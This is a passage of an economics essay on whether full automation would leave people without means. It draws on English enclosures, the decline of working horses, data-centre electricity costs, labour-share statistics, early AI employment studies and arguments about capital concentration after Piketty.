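People have lost access to land before while the economy around them grew. In much of eighteenth-century England, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields. Many places also had common land, where local people could graze animals, cut turf for fuel or dig clay. Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, most of them between 1750 and 1830, that abolished these shared rights and redivided parishes into compact private farms. An act generally needed support from the owners of about three quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could overrule many small ones. After Barton-upon-Humber was enclosed, three families owned 63% of the parish.

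Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, estimate how enclosure affected harvests and the distribution of land. Parishes chose whether to apply, and those with the most to gain were more likely to do so, so simply comparing enclosed parishes with unenclosed ones would mislead. They therefore used the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, whose bills would have gone before similar committees in Parliament. That rate affected a parish's chance of enclosure but, they argue, was unrelated to the quality of its own land.

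One study finds that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also finds that enclosure made land values within a parish more unequal, raising their Gini coefficient by 0.22 in a sample where the average was 0.74. The 45% applies to parishes whose enclosure depended on how Parliament treated their petition. For the average parish, the estimated effect on yields is 75–78% smaller, or about 10%. Earlier work by the economic historian Robert Allen put the gain at only 1.9%. So it is uncertain how much extra food enclosure produced.

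The evidence that small owners lost out is more consistent. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the same three economists cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others. Cost was probably one reason. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, so the owner of a 20-acre farm might have to pay £240, almost five times the farm's yearly income. Those who could not borrow that much might have to sell their land, even though they had a legal right to it.

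Marx called the process robbery, and argued that it created a landless workforce for the factories. Heldring and colleagues find only partial support for this. People who left enclosed parishes were more likely to move to industrial areas, mostly because enclosed parishes were closer to those areas, but they were no more likely to work in manufacturing. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) finds that most labourers in ten Midlands villages had no common rights before enclosure, so enclosure could not have taken these rights from them. They already lived on wages, as most people in rich countries do now.

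This makes the comparison with AI less comforting. A labourer with no land could get by because farms and mills needed workers, and under full automation they would not. But the comparison is too gloomy in another respect. When Parliament passed these acts, fewer than 10% of the population could vote and most seats were uncontested. A modern electorate could reject such a bill or insist on much better compensation.

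### The fate of working horses

Horses lost both their work and the land that fed them. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Farmers had fed horses because their work was worth the expense. Once tractors could do that work for less, farmers stopped breeding replacements and planted other crops on land that had grown oats and hay.

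Tractors supplied enough pulling power that the number of horses could fall by millions without causing a shortage, so the remaining horses did not become more valuable. The unwanted horses could not live off the pasture on their own because people owned it.

But owners decided how many foals their horses bred, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. People can also own land, refuse to sell it and take trespassers to court, and even those without land can vote, the advantage Leontief pointed to. These differences make a human population crash like the one horses suffered much less likely, but they depend on courts that enforce property rights and governments that respond to voters. Barnett warns that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

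### Competition for electricity

Households and AI systems already draw on the same electricity grids. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and their consumption had more than doubled in five years.

New demand can raise or lower household electricity prices. A big new customer helps pay for the grid's large fixed costs, such as power lines and substations, so everyone else's bill can fall if there is spare capacity. If supply is tight, grid operators have to use more expensive power stations, which raises the wholesale price for everybody.

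Studies of the period up to 2024 disagree about which effect was larger. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%. To isolate the effect of data centres, they used differences in capacity linked to the 1947 plan for interstate highways, which should not itself affect electricity prices. Two of the three work for EPRI, a research institute with close ties to the power industry. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper covering 2010 to 2024 estimates that data centres raised household prices, with larger increases at investor-owned utilities but none at cooperatives, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

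Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania also found a small increase in their study of 2020 to 2025. They estimated that households at the utilities they studied paid $1.70 more per megawatt-hour, as reported in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). At that rate, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $17 more per year.

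The newest evidence from wholesale electricity markets is more worrying. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025, and by 15% in northern Virginia. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3% by 2028. Roughly half of the extra money goes to power stations that could have covered their costs at a lower price. Like the landowners in the table, the owners of those plants gain because they hold something scarce that the machines need.

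Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* reports that the price of guaranteed capacity rose by roughly 1,000% in two years on the grid run by PJM, which serves 67 million people. PJM had estimated that higher capacity costs could add 1.5–5% to some household bills.

The rules for sharing costs can matter as much as scarcity. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a November 2026 study in which Cornell University researchers examined spending on transmission lines in four large grids. In 2025, data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of this spending but paid about $3 billion, while households were responsible for less than $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion. The researchers blame formulas that divide the cost of new lines according to past consumption, even though new customers create much of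 the need for them.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) model what would happen if Texas had to supply 371 announced data centre projects by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for the same 10,000 kilowatt-hours. If developers can build new gas plants near the data centres, the increase drops to 0.92 cents. Electricity therefore resembles land until new power stations and lines can be built, and after that it behaves more like ordinary capital. None of these increases comes close to making electricity unaffordable for most American households, although even a small one is hard on a family that already struggles to pay.

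Data centres are also only part of the reason electricity bills have gone up. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a 2026 literature review from Columbia University, finds that average prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. Prices then rose faster than inflation in 2025 for reasons that varied by region, and growing demand was only one of them.

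Even so, voters increasingly blame data centres for higher electricity prices. Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates* cites polls in which the share of people who did so rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. Many towns and cities have imposed moratoriums on new data centres or fought individual projects, and state legislators have introduced bills to ban them. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect households from higher bills, and by October more than 300 organisations had joined. EconoTimes notes that the company announcements it reviewed describe the firms' plans but give no figures for household bills before and after.

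## What has happened to workers' incomes so far?

The evidence on pay comes from partial automation, because nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the work. The longest record is from Britain. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, during and after the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who described the distress of English workers in 1845, as that period was ending.

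| Growth per year | Output per worker | Part due to more capital per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.11 points | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.13 points | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.37 points | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.30 points | 1.61% |

On these figures, average real pay did not rise between 1800 and 1830, by which time a child who had entered a mill at ten in 1800 was forty.

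### How Allen measured the pause, and what ended it

Allen took existing estimates of British output and an existing index of manual workers' earnings, which he raised by 14% to allow for salaried and self-employed people. He multiplied pay by the number of workers to get the national wage bill, multiplied rents by the area of farmland to get landlords' income, and counted the rest of output as profit. By this reckoning, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to about 60% by 1900. The profit share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%. Because Allen calculated profit as a remainder, any error in the estimates of wages or output carries over into the profit figure.

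Allen explains the two phases with a growth model in which people save out of profits and rents but not out of wages. The new machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners saved much of the extra profit and invested it. By the middle of the century they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, and from then on wages rose along with output. This resembles the recovery Ricardo predicted in his chapter on machinery, but it took about two generations.

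Other historians give more weight to bad luck. Wars and poor harvests made food expensive early in the century, the Corn Laws kept grain prices high until 1846, and cheap American wheat later brought them down. Allen suggests these events may have been incidental, since his model reproduces both phases without them. This shows that a pause could have happened without them, but they could still have made it longer or deeper.

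The wage series itself is in dispute. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster than Allen's figures indicate and output more slowly, which would make workers the winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Crafts, who helped to produce the output estimates that Allen used, presents a subtler challenge in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). With newer data, he still finds that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output per worker, but that the labour share changed little.

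Wages can buy little more even as output per worker grows and labour's share of it holds steady, if the things workers make become cheaper relative to the things they buy. Suppose a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth a year and earns the value of 60 yards. Sixty years later, a weaver makes 146 yards and earns the value of 88, which is still 60%. If cloth has meanwhile become 23% cheaper relative to food, rent and everything else the weaver buys, the new wage buys only 12% more than the old one. Allen had considered this possibility, and he still found that the labour share, measured at the prices of the time, fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

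Allen and Crafts agree that workers' purchasing power lagged far behind output, but disagree about whether the owners of capital received the difference. Whether people are left without means depends more on their purchasing power than on who received the difference.

### The American labour share

Pay in the United States is also growing more slowly than output. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, which covers all businesses except farms. Pay includes benefits.

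| Change on a year earlier | Output per hour | Real pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Over the three full years, output per hour rose by 7.7% and real pay by 3.7%. The labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Figures for a single quarter are unreliable because later revisions can change them. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share for the second quarter at 52.8%, a record low at the time. The government then revised its national accounts and raised its estimate of pay. The second-quarter figure must now be at least 53.0%, because the third quarter's 53.0% is the record low. The next revision is due on 8 December.

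Much of the decline came before modern AI such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In the series that Autor and Kausik use, the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Their series covers the whole economy and the Bureau's covers only businesses, so the difference between 58.4% and the Bureau's 53.0% does not measure the change since 2019.

Economists have blamed the earlier decline on new technology, foreign competition, dominant companies, weaker unions and demographic change. Technology alone does not explain the decline well. Autor and Kausik also find that the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021 in the other eleven rich countries they study, taken together, even though companies there could buy much the same machines.

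The effect of a falling labour share on wages depends on why it fell. Autor and Kausik estimate that the fall contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced workers' share also raised output. But they assume competitive markets. If the share fell because powerful companies could charge more or pay less, Autor and Kausik would expect the fall to have reduced wages directly.

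### Three disputes over measurement

The first difficulty is self-employment, because a café owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the café, and no record separates the two. The Bureau assumes that owners earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If an owner makes $100,000 from 2,000 hours of work and employees earn $30 an hour, $60,000 counts as labour income and $40,000 as capital income. If that owner could earn only $20 an hour elsewhere, this method overstates the labour income and understates the capital income. Allen made a similar assumption about British business owners, valuing their work at what salaried employees earned and counting the rest of their income, including any reward for business skill, as profit.

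The Bureau measures output before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. This affects the labour share more as companies buy more AI chips, which lose their value within a few years. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays 53 in wages and needs 15 for replacements. The labour share is 53% of total output, but 62% of the 85 that people can actually consume or add to their wealth. If a new data centre produces 5 a year and needs 5 a year in new chips, the labour share of total output drops to 50.5%. The share after replacements stays at 62%, and nobody has become richer or poorer. Depreciation could explain some of the recent decline.

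When rents rise, measures of the labour share that cover the whole economy fall even if no employer has changed anyone's pay. This is because national accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and hardly any of this imaginary rent is wages. The Bureau avoids the problem by leaving out owner-occupied homes. It also leaves out government and non-profit organisations, so its measure covers about 77% of the American economy.

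Regardless of how economists settle these disputes, the labour share does not measure a typical worker's income. It counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, so it could hold steady while most people's pay fell.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists try to isolate the effect of AI by comparing people whose work AI can do with people whose work it mostly can't. The best-known attempt, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses monthly records for individual employees from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. It sorts occupations by their exposure to AI. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, for example, while care work in people's homes is not. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to those in less exposed ones, after controlling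 for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a bad year for sales. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extended the data to June 2026, by which time the gap had grown to 19%. It comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. Base pay has barely responded, and the paper finds no evidence of widespread job losses.

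According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not the share of jobs lost. If both groups started at 100, they would now be at about 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

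Some of that growth could come from young people taking different jobs than they otherwise would have. If each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten who would have become programmers train as electricians instead, the groups end up with 90 and 110. The first group is then 18% smaller than the second, although all 200 people have jobs. The comparison can indicate that AI is changing which jobs young people get, but it cannot by itself show how many of them are out of work.

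It also relies on the assumption that the two groups would have developed alike without generative AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the groups were already diverging before generative AI. The pattern is also stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They therefore call their results early, descriptive indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

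An effect of this size could easily go unnoticed in national totals. 陳's *AI正衝擊年輕軟體開發人員 研究揭「不被淘汰」關鍵*, a Chinese-language news article on the monthly ADP and Stanford dashboard, reports that early-career workers are only about 7% of the 4.6 million employees the dashboard covers. Even if all of them worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would reduce total employment by only 1.3%. In the year to April 2026, employment across all ages fell by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations and rose by 0.1% in less exposed ones.

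### New graduates in the summer of 2026

Survey data are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate to study 22- to 25-year-olds who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

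Fairlie and Wu find no unusual jump in young graduates' unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Including them raises graduate unemployment by almost two percentage points, but this wider measure shows no significant increase in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu do find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had tested remote work as an explanation for the payroll gap and found it insufficient.

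The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a restaurant job is missing from the payroll count of young programmers but isn't counted as unemployed. That graduate may well earn less, but neither study follows people from one occupation to another. Fairlie and Wu's survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll records do, so it could miss a modest effect. Their comparison with young people without degrees would miss any harm that AI did to both groups equally.

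Other research is just as divided. Fairlie and Wu cite four studies, including the payroll study, that find sizeable declines in employment or hiring, or changes in unemployment claims, in occupations exposed to AI. They cite another four that find limited effects or support other explanations. They suggest that earlier studies may have been done too soon to detect an effect on graduates, since 2026 may be the first year in which enough companies used AI at work.

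### Does investment in AI hold down pay elsewhere?

AI could also lower wages without doing anyone's job, by drawing investment away from the equipment workers use. The Nobel laureate Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that this is already happening. He expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The mechanism is much like Trammell's example, in which investors fund chips instead of trucks, leaving drivers with less equipment.

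The argument is that when most people who want work have it, an economy cannot quickly produce more of everything, so companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push up interest rates for everyone else. Higher rates discourage people from building houses, offices and factories, which take decades to pay off. They have less effect on spending on chips, as Krugman explains in *AI Versus Everything Else*, because chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of their total cost.

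Since the second quarter of 2023, American investment in information technology has risen by about one percentage point of GDP, while all other private investment has fallen by about 0.85 points, according to Portfolio's *Krugman* (2026), a Hungarian article that reconstructs Krugman's charts. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, both kinds of investment rose. Krugman argues that this was because foreign investors largely financed that boom, and he sees no comparable inflow now.

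The timing fits his account but doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused. Between December 2023 and July 2026, the annual rate of spending on data centre construction rose by about $55 billion, while other private construction fell by about $100 billion. The growth in data centre construction can't have taken builders and materials from nearly twice as much other construction, so higher interest rates or something unrelated must explain the rest. AI companies' spending on equipment contributes to those higher rates, but so does the government's large deficit.

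In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman cites an estimate that a large data centre for training AI costs $8.2 billion, and says such centres typically employ 50 to 150 people once they are running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money invested elsewhere would on average support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman calculates that if the largest technology companies spend over $10 trillion on data centres by 2032, as the same estimate suggests, this investment will support roughly ten million fewer jobs than it would have elsewhere.

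He expects the ten million people to compete for other work, which would push wages down, rather than become unemployed. But his estimate assumes that every dollar would come out of other American investment, and that the average amount of capital per worker is a guide to what additional investment would do. When few people are idle, a new factory hires most of its staff from other employers, so the ten million is better understood as a rough measure of how much equipment other workers would have to do without.

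In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Noahpinion), Noah Smith responds to an earlier post by Krugman by pointing to the workers who build data centres. Construction employment has grown since late 2022, both in number and as a share of the workforce. Construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022, and in 2026 they rose faster than the national average. Smith cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that building data centres will require another 500,000 construction and trades workers by 2030. In *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them* (econjared), the economist Jared Bernstein adds that data centres account for much of the recent growth in manufacturing jobs.

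Krugman's job figures are for data centres already running, so he and Smith could both be right. Construction can support wages while companies keep building, but leave few jobs when they stop. Bernstein thinks the boom is a bubble whose collapse could do considerably more damage than the dot-com crash.

### What the record can say about full automation

These data can begin to test business leaders' predictions. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu's figures for that summer do not support this. Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is far less than half, but the employment gap is still widening and his deadline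 is 2030. Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

Official statistics show that the United States was nowhere near full automation in the autumn of 2026. Businesses were using slightly more hours of human work than a year earlier. Output per hour had grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the whole economy eventually grows by 18% a year.

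They are much less useful for judging how soon that could change. In the scenario where AGI arrives after 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so modest pay growth today fits both that path and business as usual. The British recovery offers little reassurance either, because, like the one Ricardo predicted, it depended on machinery that needed people to operate it.

The pay of experienced workers in exposed occupations may show AI's effects earlier than national averages do. In Restrepo's model, people can keep earning a premium while AI takes over most of their tasks, then lose it when AI can do the last one. Employment among older programmers has been stable, which could mean that their skills will continue to complement AI, or that AI cannot yet do their last task. If their pay began to fall towards the cost of the compute that could replace them, the second explanation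 would become much more likely.

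## Would ownership of the machines keep concentrating?

If pay fell to the cost of compute, most people's means would depend on what they own, and people own very unequal amounts. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that this kind of inequality reinforces itself and, without strong redistribution, tends to grow from one generation to the next until a major war or a spendthrift heir undoes it.

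Trammell and Patel summarise Piketty's reasons in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned more per dollar than smaller ones, which Piketty put down to better fund managers and a wider choice of investments. His shorthand is r > g, where r is the return on capital and g is the growth rate of the economy. If capital earns 5% and the economy grows by 2%, the fortune of any family that reinvests more than two fifths of its return will outgrow the economy.

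### Why accumulation has tended to correct itself

Concentrated ownership of an asset creates a lot of income inequality only if that asset earns a large share of all income. Two companies produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income. Piketty's argument therefore depends on capital's share of income rising, or at least holding up, as the rich accumulate more capital. That happens if capital and labour are gross substitutes, but most economists think they have been gross complements.

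Ada's capital on her island earns her 40 baskets. Doubling it would cut that income to 31 baskets if the new boats badly need crews, but raise it to 66 if the boats can partly replace crews. Even in the first case, if the island had many boat owners, they would keep building, because whoever builds a boat gains and the other owners bear the loss. Together they would lower their own incomes and raise everyone else's wages.

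Trammell and Patel collect evidence that real economies have worked like this. Studies of firms and industries find that capital quickly becomes less useful as more is added. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Knoblach and colleagues (2019) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

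Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck in production. If a company had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same job, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. If capital could already replace labour freely, each advance in technology should also have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

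Piketty's main evidence that capital and labour are substitutes comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. Both countries had little capital relative to their output, and capital's share of income was low, whereas it should have been high if capital and labour were complements. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argued in 2014 that the pattern reverses once one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

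The case against Piketty's account of the past is strong, but all of it comes from economies whose machines needed people. It also fits recent American data less well. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. In the third quarter of 2026, the labour share of American business was 53.0%, so capital's share was 47%. Faster depreciation may explain some of the increase in capital's share.

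### What full automation would change

A robot that needs no operator is useful no matter how few people are available to run it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect returns on capital to hold up as robots multiply, until nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Income would then be about as unequal as wealth, or more so. They put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

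Federal Reserve data suggest that 0.75 is, if anything, too low. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports how American households' wealth was divided in the second quarter of 2026:

| Households | Share of wealth | Average wealth as a multiple of the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 15% | 150 |
| Rest of the richest 1% | 17.5% | 19 |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 4 |
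| Next 40% | 28.8% | 0.7 |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.05 |

If every household within a group had the same wealth, these shares would give a Gini of 0.75. Households within each group differ, so the true figure must be higher.

Whether ownership keeps concentrating also depends on what kind of wealth people own. Trammell and Patel point out that the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and houses don't help make chips or robots. Companies would gain much more from automation, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is well over 0.9.

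Official data do not allow an exact check of that number, because the shares category in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* also covers privately held corporations. The richest 1% own about 51% of this category and the richest 10% own more than 87%, according to McGeever's *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*. The bottom half held 1.1% in early 2026, according to *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. These percentages would give a Gini of about 0.87 if everyone within each group held the same amount. Holdings within each group are very unequal, so a figure above 0.9 is plausible.

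### Four conditions for inequality to settle

Trammell and Patel think that income inequality after full automation would settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, and nobody suffered a shock to their wealth. All fortunes would then grow at the same pace, so each family would keep its share.

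Real societies break all four conditions. Wars, extravagant heirs and taxes that fall more heavily on the rich tend to narrow the gaps between fortunes, while unequal saving and unequal returns widen them. The old correction, by which this divergence lowered returns and raised wages, would no longer operate.

Suppose two families each own $1 million and capital returns 20% a year. The Savers reinvest 80% of their return, so their fortune grows by 16% a year. The Spenders reinvest 50%, so theirs grows by 10%.

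| Return on capital | Savers after 50 years | Spenders after 50 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.1 million | $3.4 million | 2 |
| 20% | $1.67 billion | $117 million | 14 |

The same saving habits that double the gap between the Savers and the Spenders at a 5% return multiply it by 14 at 20%. In the first year at 20%, the Savers live on $40,000 and the Spenders on $100,000. Fifty years later, the Savers can spend $67 million a year and the Spenders $12 million. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%.

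The Spenders have fallen far behind but are nowhere near poverty. A family that began with no capital and could no longer earn a wage would still have nothing to reinvest after 50 years, whatever the rate of return.

Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both families reinvested 80% but one earned 20% and the other 15%, the first would be almost six times as rich as the second after 50 years.

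Returns differ partly because investigating a company costs about the same whether the investor puts in a thousand dollars or a billion. Small, fast-growing companies also account for much of each year's economic growth, and most people cannot buy their shares while they are private. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They divide the value of closely held shares by the assets of non-financial corporations, so some of the rise could reflect higher share valuations rather than private firms owning a larger fraction of the machines. They attribute the trend mainly to intangible assets, such as secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value.

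One of Trammell and Patel's examples is now out of date. They wrote that an ordinary American could not invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI through a retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could invest in it. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose shares began trading publicly in June 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy some, though the gains made before the listing went to the private owners. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could narrow the gap in returns by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but they doubt the gap would disappear.

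### Inheritance without wages

Most people who build up wealth today do it from wages. They save while young and live on their savings in retirement, and the capital their savings fund raises the next generation's wages. Full automation would break this cycle. A child's wealth would then depend almost entirely on how much the parents owned, how much of it they passed on, and how many children shared it.

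New founders also regularly overtake people who inherited their wealth. *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026), from International Business Times Australia, reproduces the Bloomberg ranking of 12 November, in which only one of the ten, Jim Walton of the Walmart family, owes his place to inheritance. The biggest fortunes of 2026 are therefore poor evidence for Piketty's account, in which old wealth compounds through generations. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which an heir can own like any other machine.

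A family that squandered its capital in such an economy could almost never earn it back. Trammell and Patel predict that rich people will guard against this by putting more wealth into trusts that stop their heirs from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations would grow too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but at a 20% return, one that spent only the minimum would still grow by 15% a year.

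In the very long run, they argue, almost everything would belong to those who started richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk. A fortune grows slowly if its owner takes too little risk, and too much eventually ruins it. If a bet that pays even money wins 60% of the time, staking a fifth of one's wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth, while staking everything each round almost certainly leads to bankruptcy.

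A comment on the essay questions whether the eventual owners would be human. It argues that AI systems would understand new forms of capital better than people do, so the human share would shrink to roughly zero. For that to happen, the law would have to let AI systems own property, or people would have to lose control of assets they still legally owned.

### Paper gains and income

The richest 1% of Americans now hold 32.5% of the country's wealth, up from 22.5% in 1990, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. This is their largest share in Federal Reserve records, which go back to 1989. Piketty, using a different method, estimates that they held nearly half just before the Great Depression. In an email to the news outlet Stateline, he wrote that there was "nothing natural" about today's concentration, which he blamed on policy,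 and that politics could reverse it quite quickly.

The bottom half's share of wealth was 3.5% in 1989, peaked at 4.1% in 1992, fell below 1% after the housing crash and has since risen to 2.3%. Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich* reports that this group's wealth has grown by a larger percentage since 2019 than any other group's. But it started from so little that the average is still only about $63,000 per household.

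Most of the increase in wealth at the top comes from rising share prices. Between the end of 2019 and June 2026, the richest 0.1% gained $14.5 trillion, about $10 trillion of it from stocks and mutual funds. Their wealth slipped slightly in the first quarter of 2026, to $25.1 trillion, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). It then rose to about $28 trillion in three months, too quickly for machines taking over more of the economy to explain the gain.

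Someone whose shares double in price receives no money from the gain until they sell, and the price may fall before then. The price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can rise years before the company makes a profit. Moritz Kuhn, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, describes American inequality as a race between the housing market and the stock market, because middle-class families hold their wealth mostly in homes and the rich hold theirs mostly in shares.

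The largest AI fortunes fluctuate the most. Musk became the first trillionaire on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX shares began trading, but was worth $957 billion by 24 June. TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) reports that he passed $1 trillion again in October and stood at $902 billion on 3 December. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), citing the Forbes ranking, reports that Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in November. Larry Ellison of Oracle lost about 40% of his fortune in a year.

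The number of billionaires worldwide grew 13% in a year to a record 3,300, with combined wealth of $19.7 trillion (Hong, 2026, *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world*). AI makes up nearly 40% of what Hong calls "moonshot" fortunes. The count comes from the Swiss bank UBS (Haber, 2026, *12 milyarder 4 milyardan fazla insandan zengin!*). The latter article also cites the charity Oxfam's finding that 12 billionaires own more than the poorest four billion people combined, a comparison that mainly reflects how little those four billion own.

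The recent rise in wealth concentration mostly reflects higher share prices, driven by investors' expectation that AI will earn its owners a great deal. If those profits don't arrive, much of the rise will reverse. Paper wealth still matters, because shares carry votes and their owners can borrow against them to pay for houses or political campaigns.

The American shares are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, they rest on a survey held every three years, and Federal Reserve staff project the results forward to the current quarter.

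### Does capital's share have to approach 100%?

Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the remedy and the forecast behind it. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share, but thinks a rise to nearly 100% requires much stronger assumptions.

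Investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward at 3–5% a year and thinks the newest AI hardware could lose 30% of its value annually, mainly because better models replace it. On those figures, each additional $100,000 worth of chips has to earn about $33,000 a year, no matter how many chips already exist. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also raises the required return by making each machine obsolete sooner. If returns ever fell below this level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

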